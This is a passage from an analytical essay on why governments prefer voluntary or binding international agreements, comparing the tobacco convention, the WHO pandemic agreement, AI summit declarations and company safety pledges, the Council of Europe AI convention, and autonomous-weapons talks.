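A later estimate was more favourable. Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues (2024), in *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention*, compared smoking in 170 countries in the ten years before and the ten years after each ratified the convention. They focused on people under 25, who are more likely to respond to prices and warnings, and estimated that the world had 24 million fewer young smokers than earlier trends implied, with a plausible range of 0.4 million to 47.6 million.

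| | Hoffman and colleagues | Paraje and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Cigarettes smoked per adult | Smokers under 25 |
| Trend before the treaty | From 1970 | Ten years before ratification |
| China | Included, then removed as a check | Excluded |
| Overall result | No detectable acceleration | 15.5% fewer young smokers than projected |
| Rich countries | Fell faster than predicted | Share who smoke fell more slowly than before |
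| Poorer countries | Rose above prediction | Share who smoke fell faster than before |

The studies' findings differ most on where the treaty worked. Some of the difference could be because they measured different things, since existing smokers in a growing economy may buy more cigarettes while fewer teenagers start smoking. Hoffman and colleagues got the same global result without China, so leaving out China does not explain the difference.

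Each study also has a weakness the other avoids. A trend going back to 1970 may be a poor guide to what would have happened after 2003 without the treaty. Paraje and colleagues relied on smoking estimates that statisticians had smoothed and filled in where surveys were missing, and smoothing can hide or blur the breaks their method is meant to detect. Neither study had a good comparison group, because nearly every country joined the treaty.

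The tobacco treaty left the size of any tax increase to each government. In the 23 countries that raised tobacco taxes by at least ten percentage points of the price, the number of young smokers fell 28% below the earlier trend, compared with 12% in countries with smaller increases or none.

### From health regulations to a pandemic agreement

Binding rules on infectious disease are much older than the tobacco convention. Governments adopted the first WHO regulations on the subject in 1951 and later renamed them the International Health Regulations. The 2005 version requires states to notify the WHO within 24 hours of identifying an event that might become an international emergency, and to maintain the laboratories and staff needed to detect one. It has 196 parties but no penalties for states that break the rules. In early 2020, many governments restricted travel against the WHO's advice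 and suffered no legal consequences.

After COVID-19, governments negotiated a new treaty and amendments to the regulations at the same time. The Assembly adopted the amendments in June 2024. They created a new alert level called a "pandemic emergency" and an arrangement to help poorer countries find funds. Because regulations bind every party that does not object, the amendments took effect in September 2025 without ratification. The United States had rejected them that July.

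The pandemic treaty took longer than the amendments to the International Health Regulations. More than two dozen leaders called for a treaty in March 2021, and negotiators missed their first deadline in May 2024. The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025 as a convention, so unlike the amendments, it needs ratification. In the committee vote the day before, 124 countries voted for it, none voted against it and 11 abstained. The agreement includes duties on prevention and research, but it mostly lets governments decide what is appropriate for them.

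Negotiators postponed the hardest question to an annex on "pathogen access and benefit sharing". Countries that find a dangerous virus would quickly share samples and genetic data and get some of the resulting products in return. Under the outline already agreed, participating manufacturers would aim to supply the WHO with 20% of the vaccines, tests and treatments they make during a pandemic, at least half of that for free.

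WHO (2025) reported that governments planned to submit the annex to the Assembly in May 2026. They extended the talks in March and again in May, and now have until the Assembly of May 2027, unless they call a special session sooner. The delay holds up the whole treaty because, according to PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas, states cannot sign it until they have adopted the annex. The treaty was therefore not yet binding on any state in December 2026, a year and a half after governments adopted it.

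Negotiators met from 14 to 18 September 2026 without reaching consensus. They were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential, which laboratories and databases should take part, and who should supervise the system. Some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for a network that campaigns on behalf of developing countries. *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (Health Policy Watch, 2026) reported that month that one of the original agreement's architects was more worried about delay. In November a senior French diplomat, Anne-Claire Amprou, joined the leadership of the talks (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement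 PABS Annex* reports that governments have repeated their commitment to the new deadline.

### Who opposed binding duties on pandemics

Drug companies opposed some treaty duties and wanted others. Their international federation argued that companies should share technology only on terms they had agreed to, and that governments should protect patents. But manufacturers also need rapid access to new viruses, which a treaty could guarantee, and they objected mainly to the conditions attached to that access.

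Firms have accepted binding conditions before, under a voluntary agreement between governments. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu because foreign companies were using them to develop vaccines that Indonesia could not afford. Governments responded in 2011 with a voluntary framework for influenza rather than a treaty. Under the framework, manufacturers that receive samples through the WHO's network must sign enforceable contracts promising vaccines or other help in return.

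Some politicians objected that the pandemic agreement would give the WHO power over national policy. Slovakia insisted on the committee vote in 2025 and then abstained. The agreement's supporters had already added a clause saying that the WHO's staff could not order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccinations. The clause did not satisfy everyone, which suggests that some opponents objected more to the WHO itself than to any particular duty.

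The United States went furthest by leaving the WHO altogether. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Donald Trump ordered the withdrawal and an end to American participation in the pandemic talks. He blamed the organisation for mishandling COVID-19 and said it demanded unfairly large payments. The withdrawal took effect in January 2026. Trump had begun the same process in 2020, but Joe Biden cancelled it on taking office. Drug lobbying does not easily explain the decision, since the American government lost its vote on rules that will affect American manufacturers.

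The dispute between rich and poor states has delayed the annex most. Each group has wanted the other's obligations to be binding and its own to be flexible. Many developing countries want anyone who uses their samples or data to sign a contract first, so that benefits are guaranteed. European governments and others with large drug industries have wanted easier access and more freedom for manufacturers. But European governments were also among the first to call for a binding treaty, and they pressed for strong duties to monitor diseases in people and animals. Poorer countries worried that they would have to pay for this monitoring.

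This kind of bargaining would slow the talks even if no leader faced an election. Delay is also a poor measure of how much governments care about the future, because a developing country that refuses a weak annex may be holding out for a deeper treaty.

### Whether COVID-19 lengthened political horizons

A disaster can make leaders prepare for the next one even if they still plan only as far as the next election. If a severe pandemic has a 2% chance of starting in any year, the chance of one during a four-year term is about 8%, so even a leader who ignores everything after the next election has some reason to prepare. If living through COVID-19 raises the leader's estimate to 5% a year, the estimated chance during the term rises to about 19%. Preparation then looks more than twice as valuable over the same four years.

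We would expect leaders who had begun to plan further ahead to keep accepting early burdens as memory of the pandemic faded, and leaders who were only more alarmed to act quickly and then lose interest. The revision of the International Health Regulations shows how useful alarm can be. Governments asked for it in 1995 but made slow progress until the SARS outbreak of 2003, then finished within two years.

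After COVID-19, leaders seem to have acted more from alarm than from long-term thinking. They called for a treaty during the pandemic and adopted one five years after it began, but only by leaving out the part that would cost companies and governments most. In June 2026 the WHO's head and Brazil's president were still appealing to other leaders to finish the treaty, in WHO's *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026). The American surveys suggest that voters favour preparation but seldom notice who pays for it, and such voters would put little pressure on leaders to finish the treaty.

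The political explanation does not fit well either. COVID-19 helped produce a treaty text rather than a declaration, and most countries have kept negotiating binding terms through elections and changes of leader. The pandemic seems to have affected governments' initial choice of a treaty. Since then, the dispute over who should pay has determined how much they have achieved.

### What tobacco had that infant formula lacked

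Tobacco is harmful even when people use it as its makers intend, whereas formula is safe when prepared carefully with clean water, and some babies need it. Governments could therefore treat cigarette companies as opponents, and the tobacco convention requires governments to protect their health policies from the industry's interests. Formula makers, by contrast, helped shape the 1979 guidelines and the drafting of the code.

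Where the harm occurred also mattered. Unsafe formula feeding did the most damage in poor countries, while the largest manufacturers were Swiss and American. If the US government had backed stronger formula rules, it would have faced complaints from its own companies in order to help families abroad. Smoking, by contrast, killed many people in rich countries, so their governments had something to gain at home from stronger rules.

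Many governments had also faced political opposition to regulating tobacco before they negotiated the treaty. By 1997, 96 countries had banned cigarette advertising on television, while few had comparable laws on formula in 1981. Parts of the tobacco convention required little change from governments with such laws, and their own companies had already failed to block those laws.

In 1981 governments debated whether the infant formula code should take the form of regulations or a recommendation. The WHO had not yet used its power to make a convention, which would have let the United States stay out while other countries bound themselves, as the tobacco convention later did. Regulations would also have let the United States stay out, but only if it openly rejected them, and the Executive Board wanted unanimity more than a binding text.

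Finally, tobacco control could bring in money before the next election, while restricting formula advertising raised none. Higher cigarette taxes raise revenue within months, long before they prevent many deaths, and the World Bank's research gave finance ministers a reason to support health ministers.

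## AI summits, company pledges and the Council of Europe convention

Governments have dealt with the risks of civilian AI almost entirely through voluntary commitments. Between 2019 and 2026 they endorsed a set of principles, a code of conduct and four summit declarations, and persuaded companies to make their own promises. They also negotiated one binding treaty, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which had not entered into force by October 2026. Some governments considered binding and voluntary texts within months of each other and did not always prefer the voluntary one.

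### What governments signed

In May 2019 the OECD's 36 members and six other countries adopted five principles for trustworthy AI, including transparency and accountability. A month later the G20 governments, including China, endorsed principles drawn from them. In October 2023 the G7 governments published the Hiroshima code of conduct for companies that develop the most advanced AI systems. It lists eleven actions, such as testing for dangerous abilities and reporting publicly on a system's limits. Companies decide whether to follow the code, and in 2025 the OECD opened a reporting scheme for those that want to show how they apply it.

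Four summits followed, each with its own declaration.

| Agreement | Who joined | Main content | Who refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Cooperation on identifying risks | No government that attended |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | Work towards shared thresholds for severe risks | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 signatories, including China and India | Open, inclusive and sustainable AI | United States and United Kingdom |
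| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and two organisations | Wide access to AI and voluntary cooperation | No leading AI power |

At Bletchley Park in England, governments agreed that the most capable models might cause catastrophic harm and supported a scientific report on the risks, but they did not attempt enforceable rules. In *The AI Governance Arms Race*, Csernatoni (2024) described such meetings as "pageantry", in which leaders display their diplomatic engagement and produce symbolic declarations. Her description is close to premise 1, that signing earns credit at once, but she did not measure whether voters gave the leaders any credit.

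The Paris summit does not fit premise 1 well. The United States and Britain refused to sign its statement, even though it created no legal duty and signing should have been an easy way to look responsible. The US vice president, JD Vance, used his speech there to warn against excessive regulation. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not go far enough on national security.

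A year later the same American administration signed the New Delhi Declaration, which Fortune (2026) described as a nonbinding agreement on inclusive, human-centred AI. According to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), it contained no concrete commitments but highlighted voluntary schemes such as pooling research capacity. Britain, China and Russia also signed (ThePrint, 2026). The number of signatories grew after the summit, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) counts 91. The title of MeriTalk's *US Backs New Delhi AI Pact Emphasizing Innovation, Voluntary Safeguards* (2026) suggests what had changed. The legal form was the same in both years, so the American decision to sign must have depended on something else, most likely the content and politics of each summit.

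### Whether companies kept their pledges

In July 2023, seven American AI companies made eight commitments to the White House. They promised, for example, to test models before release and to prevent the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Nine more companies had joined by the summer of 2024.

The Seoul summit produced a more demanding company pledge. Sixteen developers from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. They also promised to publish their plans before the Paris summit.

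Many met that deadline. *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, which Wildeford wrote during the Paris summit, lists new or updated safety frameworks from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found published policies from twelve companies. Twenty companies had joined the Seoul pledge by then, so a sizeable minority had apparently not published a policy.

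*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies that had made the White House commitments. It used a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments and gave credit only for conduct that companies had disclosed publicly. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was slightly above half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

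The study measures whether outsiders can tell that a company has kept its commitments. A company that protects its weights could still score zero, because companies have good reasons to keep their security arrangements secret. But outsiders' ability to check matters a great deal for a voluntary commitment, since public exposure is often the only penalty for breaking it.

In the *AI Safety Index*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation that favours stricter regulation, reviewers grade companies on their safety practices, whether or not the companies have promised anything. In the December 2025 edition, no company got an overall grade above C+, and none got above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. These grades depend heavily on the reviewers' standards. They are also poor evidence of broken promises, because a company can keep a modest pledge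 and still get a low grade.

Neither study could test the most important promise made in Seoul, which was not to develop or release a model that is too dangerous. A company keeps that promise automatically until it builds such a model, and each company sets its own threshold for what is too dangerous. The promise to publish a framework was easier to check and to keep.

Companies can also withdraw from their pledges. Wildeford cites Google, which said in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance, after employees protested against a military contract. It dropped the promise in 2025, citing competition and a complicated geopolitical situation. That August, 60 British members of parliament accused Google of breaking its Seoul pledge by waiting until weeks after a model's release to publish safety information about it. Google denied it, and the politicians had no way under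 the pledge to take the matter further.

### What the Council of Europe convention requires

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union, that works mainly on human rights. Its members began to consider a treaty on AI in 2019 and opened the finished convention for signature in September 2024. The United States, Canada, Japan and Israel joined the negotiations as non-members.

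Under the convention (Council of Europe, 2024), each party must "adopt or maintain" measures to make the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must also have rules on transparency, accountability, equality and privacy. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must be able to complain to an authority and must get enough information to contest a decision.

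Under the Council of Europe convention, governments that join must assess and reduce the risks of AI systems, and require testing before first use "where appropriate". They must consider whether some uses are so incompatible with human rights that they need a ban or moratorium. Each party must give an independent body the power to oversee compliance, and report to the other parties within two years of joining. The convention provides for the "friendly settlement" of disputes but sets no penalties.

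Three exclusions greatly narrow the convention's scope. Governments do not have to apply it to activities that protect national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. It does not cover national defence at all. It also does not cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights or democracy. In most cases, the convention would therefore not apply to a company that trains an extremely capable model and runs it inside its own laboratory, even though some of the worst risks that the Seoul companies promised to guard against could arise there.

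Governments must apply the convention to public authorities and to private companies acting on their behalf. They must also "address" the risks from other private companies, either by applying the convention's principles and duties to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". Each government declares its choice when it signs or ratifies the convention and can change it at any time.

Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second, according to the page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl. The EU also chose the first, but declared that it would carry out the duties through its existing AI Act.

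### How companies dropped out of the draft

An early draft of the convention, from June 2022, covered AI activities "regardless of whether" public or private actors carried them out. It also gave individuals specific rights, such as a right to have a human review a decision. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, compared the published drafts and found that both provisions were gone by July 2023. Since the negotiators met in private and did not publish their positions, it is hard to say which governments were responsible.

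The dispute over companies continued into 2024. The United States and several allies threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to private companies, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*. They wanted the treaty to cover companies only if a government chose to include them, while the EU wanted it to cover companies unless a government chose to exclude them. Under the EU's approach, a government would have to exclude its companies publicly, whereas under the other it could leave them out without announcing it.

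The final text is a compromise under which every party must address private companies but can decide how. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* attributes the more flexible option to pressure from the United States and other governments. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, made up of legislators from the member states, had always wanted the treaty to cover private companies. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports that the Assembly welcomed the final draft but regretted that it did not cover public and private actors equally.

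Industry had lobbied for this result. In January 2024, a letter published by SIIA (2024), an American software industry association, urged Secretary of State Antony Blinken to keep binding standards for private industry out of the treaty. It argued that such standards would hand American regulatory authority to "an unelected European body" and threaten the country's lead in AI.

The letter shows what the firms wanted, but its timing limits its value as evidence for premise 2, that organised firms oppose binding rules early. Negotiators had removed the direct rules for companies at least six months before the letter. It may have strengthened the American position in the last round, though Washington had its own reasons to protect an industry it regarded as strategically important. Other lobbying may have come earlier, but the published drafts would not reveal it.

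### Is the convention binding because it is shallow?

The convention's designers expected deeper commitments to reduce participation. In 2020 a preparatory committee compared two options, an ordinary convention with detailed duties and individual rights and a "framework" convention of broad principles. Stoyanova reports that the committee thought a framework would avoid detailed rules that might be premature and rigid rules that might obstruct innovation, and that states would be more willing to bind themselves to it. This last reason is almost the same as the claim that governments accept binding treaties in return for shallow obligations.

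The word "maintain" also keeps the convention shallow, because a government whose laws already meet the standard does not have to change anything. The EU's declaration, for example, relies on a regulation adopted before the convention opened for signature, so the convention requires almost no immediate change from the EU.

Stoyanova argues, however, that the convention's general wording does not necessarily make its duties weak, because courts can read its principles together with the rest of human rights law. The European Court of Human Rights already uses other treaties in this way. That could give the convention some force in Europe over time, but it would do little to bind the United States, Canada or Japan, which are outside the court's jurisdiction.

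A treaty can also become deeper if a government's plans change. If a future European majority wanted to repeal the EU's AI law without replacing it, the treaty's duty to maintain suitable measures would be an obstacle. A pledge would offer much less protection against repeal.

Although the convention's obligations are shallow, its signatories have been slow to ratify it. By June 2026 it had 21 signatories, the latest being Albania (Council of Europe, 2026). Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026, after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101 (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Overheid.nl showed the same totals in October.

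The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU is not itself a member, so its ratification does not count towards the three. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately, so the three will probably have to come from the 15 other members that have signed, such as Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. (A leaflet from the Council of Europe says that all G7 members are signatories. That is true only if the EU's signature counts for France, Germany and Italy.)

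The United States signed the convention in September 2024, two months before a presidential election, but it did not appear on the Senate committee's August 2026 list of treaties. As with Kyoto and the tobacco convention, an American government took whatever credit came from signing without ratifying the treaty. But this convention had so little public profile that it is hard to believe Joe Biden's administration signed it to win votes.

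Britain's Labour government signed the binding convention in September 2024 but refused to sign the voluntary Paris statement five months later. Canada and Japan signed the convention on the last day of the Paris summit. None of these governments seems to have treated legal form as the main danger. They were willing to sign a binding text that required little and left the treatment of companies open. The convention therefore supports the claim that content matters more than form, although a single treaty cannot prove that governments accepted it because it required little.

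### What AI companies spent and argued

The digital industry spent $175 million on lobbying in Brussels in 2025, over 50% more than four years earlier, according to figures cited in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British policy institute Chatham House. That total covers all digital policy, so only part of it concerned AI. For comparison, Britain committed £100 million over two years to its AI Safety Institute when it set the institute up. Governments have also lobbied for their own companies. Wilkinson and colleagues note that France and Germany succeeded in weakening the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models by arguing that strict rules would make European firms less competitive.

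In the United States, the AI industry began funding political groups to influence elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future reported raising $125 million in 2025 for the 2026 midterms. Its founders said they wanted one national policy instead of differing state laws, and they supported candidates who would favour the industry's growth. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who want stronger safeguards.

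These campaigns were about domestic laws, not an AI treaty. They still matter for premise 2, because a treaty would usually need domestic law to bind companies. A senator who expects millions of dollars in hostile advertising over a state or federal rule will expect the same over a treaty that requires such a rule.

An organised industry can lose heavily when opponents notice what it wants. In 2025 several large technology companies and investors supported a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. The vote preserved states' power to regulate AI, though it did not impose any particular rule on companies. Donald Trump then tried to restrict state regulation by executive order in December.

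Companies have also asked for regulation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee in May 2023 that the government should license the most powerful models, and he called for an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Two years later he warned senators against requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model. In September 2025 Anthropic supported a California law that requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The law made part of the companies' Seoul pledges mandatory, so a developer that already kept that part had little to lose and could expect its rivals to do the same.

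### A proposal for agreed limits

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. Companies would raise the limits over time, but only after showing they had adequate safeguards for the next level. The two men said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

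An agreement of this kind needs a measure of ability that companies can compare. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten every time, its perplexity is 10. A lower number means better prediction, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity that models could not go below until the safeguards were ready.

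Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. That training could improve a model's planning or programming while its perplexity stayed within the limit.

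The exchange suggests that companies do not always resist restrictions. One explanation is that a shared limit would avoid the main drawback of slowing down alone, which is falling behind rivals. Voluntary limits would still let companies choose the measure and decide when it had stopped being useful. Brockman helped fund a campaign against differing state rules and then proposed limits that companies would agree among themselves, which shows that opponents of state laws do not necessarily oppose every restriction.

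### Do worried voters change their votes?

In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties' supporters, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in each. In one, a Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

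These answers are evidence against the idea that voters don't care about long-term risks, but they do not show that a leader would gain by accepting binding rules. The polls measured what people think about AI, not how much it matters to them compared with prices or health care. Pollsters also did not ask people to choose between a treaty and a declaration, and someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might be satisfied with either.

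Suppose AI decides the vote of only 2% of people, and they divide the same way as the whole AP-NORC sample. A candidate who promised to slow AI down would gain about 1.3 votes per hundred and lose about 0.2 against an opponent who promised to speed it up. That net gain of 1.1 could decide a close race, but a well-funded opponent might take away more votes with advertisements about something else.

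Agreement between the two parties' supporters may weaken the effect further. If both candidates say they want safe AI, a worried voter has no reason to prefer either on this issue, as in Battaglini and Harstad's model. The 99–1 Senate vote suggests that politicians did not want to appear to side with the industry, but it gives little indication of what they would do if supporting stronger rules meant fighting companies and a president who opposed them.

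A better test would compare similar districts in which candidates took different positions on AI and voters knew about it. Super PAC spending complicates even this comparison, because the groups choose races where they think they can make a difference. A candidate who wins with their support might have won anyway.

### The case against an AI treaty

Keegan McBride, of the Oxford Internet Institute, and Adam Thierer, of the R Street Institute, a free-market policy group, think American leaders should refuse binding limits even if accepting them would win votes. They give three main reasons in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (2025).

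Governments cannot agree on what a binding AI treaty should achieve. People within a single country disagree about what makes an AI model "safe" or "aligned" with human values, so democracies and authoritarian states are much less likely to agree. Compliance would also be hard to check. Nuclear weapons are easier to monitor because they require rare materials and large facilities, whereas inspecting an AI system might mean giving foreigners access to a company's models, data and code. Finally, rivals would cheat. If the United States kept its promises while China did not, the United States would lose its lead and everyone would be less safe.

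The last two reasons are stronger because they do not depend on electoral motives. They apply mainly to limits on what AI systems can do, and are much less convincing as objections to a duty to report accidents or to the Council of Europe convention, which does not require access to anyone's models. The first reason is also weaker than McBride and Thierer suggest. Governments can prohibit a particular use of AI without agreeing on a complete account of safe AI, just as negotiators agreed on the Montreal Protocol without a complete theory of environmental protection.

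In January 2025, McBride and Thierer also thought that fears about AI's effects on democracy and about new weapons were exaggerated. Models have become far more capable since then. If the danger is larger than they believed, it might be worth giving up more to reduce it, but cheating would be no easier to detect.

### Voluntary commitments as a first step

Wildeford argues that pledges can help prepare for legislation, because good rules are hard to write in advance and pledges let companies find out which precautions work before governments impose them on everyone. Airlines, for example, adopted safety practices through industry associations, and those practices later became the basis for official regulation.

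A pledge may also have legal effects without any new law. In negligence cases, courts consider usual industry practice when deciding whether a company took reasonable care. Suppose a safety test costs $20 million, and skipping it adds five percentage points to the chance of an accident that does $1 billion of damage. If injured people would have a one-in-ten chance of winning in court, skipping the test adds $5 million to the company's expected liability, so the company saves money by skipping it. If a widely followed pledge raised their chance of winning to one in two, the added liability would be $25 million, and the test would be worth doing.

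The argument fails for the worst accidents. A company cannot pay for damage many times larger than everything it owns, and no court could compensate the victims of a catastrophe that destroyed society. Wildeford notes that Pennsylvania passed its first dam safety law after a dam collapse killed 78 people in 1911, but a sufficiently bad AI failure might leave nobody to pass such a law. A company that keeps an expensive promise may also lose customers to one that doesn't. For these reasons he regards pledges as a beginning and expects binding rules to become necessary.

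Some voluntary pledges have been a first step towards domestic or regional law. California's statute is one example, and the European Union has linked its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to duties under the AI Act. But the four summit declarations have so far led only to more declarations, and the text signed in New Delhi was no closer to a treaty than the one signed at Bletchley Park.

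### Waiting for a crisis or a change in incentives

Wilkinson and colleagues think it may take a disaster for governments to agree to binding international rules on AI. The United States and China each put national advantage first, other countries want access to the technology more than they want to restrict it, and regulators lack the expertise to check what companies tell them. Better summits will not remove these obstacles. A financial collapse caused by AI, or a system its developers could not control, might remove them by making inaction worse for governments than cooperation.

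After the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986, governments agreed to binding conventions that the Cold War had blocked. They adopted the first two, on reporting accidents and providing help, within five months. The political explanation is that after a crisis, voters have just seen the harm, so a leader who acts to prevent another can expect credit before the next election.

But disasters that were followed by a treaty are easier to find than those that were not. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that crises often produce bad rules and that the opportunity to make rules soon passes. COVID-19 led governments to start writing a pandemic treaty but did not settle who should pay for it. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore recommend drafting treaties in advance, agreeing on which AI risks are unacceptable, and giving public AI safety institutes formal powers to respond in an emergency.

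In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht puts more weight on incentives than on the crisis. The naval powers continued an expensive arms race for several years after the First World War, although everyone could see the case for stopping. They signed the Washington Naval Treaty in 1922, once Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more ships. He argues that the United States now wants almost nothing from other countries on AI, because it can regulate its own companies whenever it likes.

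He also sees a timing problem unrelated to elections. Negotiations take years, and governments keep changing their minds about what AI is. Talks that begin with copyright or deepfakes may end with national security, and by then more senior politicians have taken over and no longer trust the compromises their officials reached. He thinks the EU's AI Act nearly failed for this reason. He advises preparing narrow proposals that leaders could adopt at short notice, and expecting several small agreements rather than one comprehensive treaty.

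Leicht's favourite model for such an agreement is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which he calls a treaty, although the United States regarded it as nonbinding. If that deal is the best example of governments responding to a dangerous technology, a change in incentives could produce a narrow and demanding voluntary commitment just as easily as a binding treaty. The Council of Europe convention poses the opposite problem for both accounts, because governments negotiated a binding treaty on AI without a disaster or much change in the leading powers' incentives. They managed it by leaving out defence, most research and any uniform rule for private companies.

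## Autonomous weapons, the United Nations and US–China talks on AI

Russia and China take part in talks on military AI. Neither government faces competitive elections, so a focus on the next election cannot explain any reluctance they show to accept binding rules. Military rivalry is also much harder to ignore in these talks, because their subject is one the Council of Europe left out of its convention.

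### Thirteen years under a consensus rule

An autonomous weapon can choose and attack a target without a person approving that attack. In 2013 governments agreed to discuss such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that bans or limits particular weapons through separate protocols. A 1995 protocol, for example, bans lasers designed to blind people permanently.

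The parties first met on the subject in 2014 and later set up a formal group of experts. In 2019 they endorsed eleven voluntary guiding principles, including one that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. In 2023 they asked the experts to draft elements of an "instrument" in time for a conference in November 2026, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules at the UN conference on autonomous weapons in Geneva, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Reuters reported that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon (*'Killer robots'*, The News International, 2026). After talks that ran past 4 a.m. on the final morning, the conference gave itself two more years to develop an instrument, again without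 deciding whether it would be legally binding.

The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. If each party independently had a 1% chance of objecting to a treaty, the chance that nobody objected would be 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28%. With a 5% chance each, it would be about one in 700. Real objections are not independent, but a consensus rule makes a treaty unlikely even when almost everyone wants one. Under the two-thirds rule that the World Health Assembly uses for conventions, 86 votes would have been enough.

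The result therefore reflects what the least willing governments would accept and is weak evidence of what the others wanted. Some opposition also stays hidden, because a government that dislikes a treaty can keep quiet if it expects another to block it. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Activists also blamed the United States.

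Supporters could leave the convention and write a treaty among themselves. Governments did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Some observers and former military officials suggested in November that states consider doing it again.

### Who wanted a treaty and who opposed it

Most supporters of a treaty want to ban autonomous weapons that people cannot adequately control and to limit how armies use the rest. The Red Cross would also ban autonomous weapons that target people. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had hoped for a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

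The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva. American officials have long argued that the laws of war already cover these weapons and that better targeting could spare civilians. Russia also considers existing law sufficient and has pointed out that governments have not agreed on a definition of the weapons. According to ABC News, Russia and the United States oppose binding rules because they want more freedom to develop them.

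Competitive elections do not separate the two sides.

| | Leading developer of autonomous weapons | Not a leading developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Competitive elections** | United States and Israel: against a treaty | Austria, Brazil and New Zealand: for a treaty |
| **No competitive elections** | Russia: against a treaty | Cuba: for a treaty |

These are only a few of the governments involved, and others are harder to place. But these governments differ by column, not by row as premise 4 predicts. A short electoral horizon may still affect American policy, but a government can clearly resist binding rules without one.

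The timing of the harm also counts against the political explanation. Activists say armed drones have already struck targets independently in a few conflicts, so a treaty could bring some benefit soon. If distant benefits were the main obstacle, American opposition should have weakened as the weapons appeared. Instead, the United States voted for non-binding General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, then against another in 2025.

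### Pressure from arms makers or fear of rivals

The table is consistent with premise 2, on the costs to organised firms. It is equally consistent with an explanation based on rivalry between countries, because the countries with the most to lose commercially are also the ones whose armies most want the weapons.

Russia helps to separate the two. The state owns much of its arms industry and is fighting a war in which both sides depend on drones, so the government has reason to oppose a treaty even if no manufacturer asks it to. An American dispute points the same way. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons, and the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using them. There the government wanted fewer restrictions than its supplier did. (Other American companies build autonomous weapons and would presumably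 lose sales under a treaty, so one dispute cannot rule out industry pressure.)

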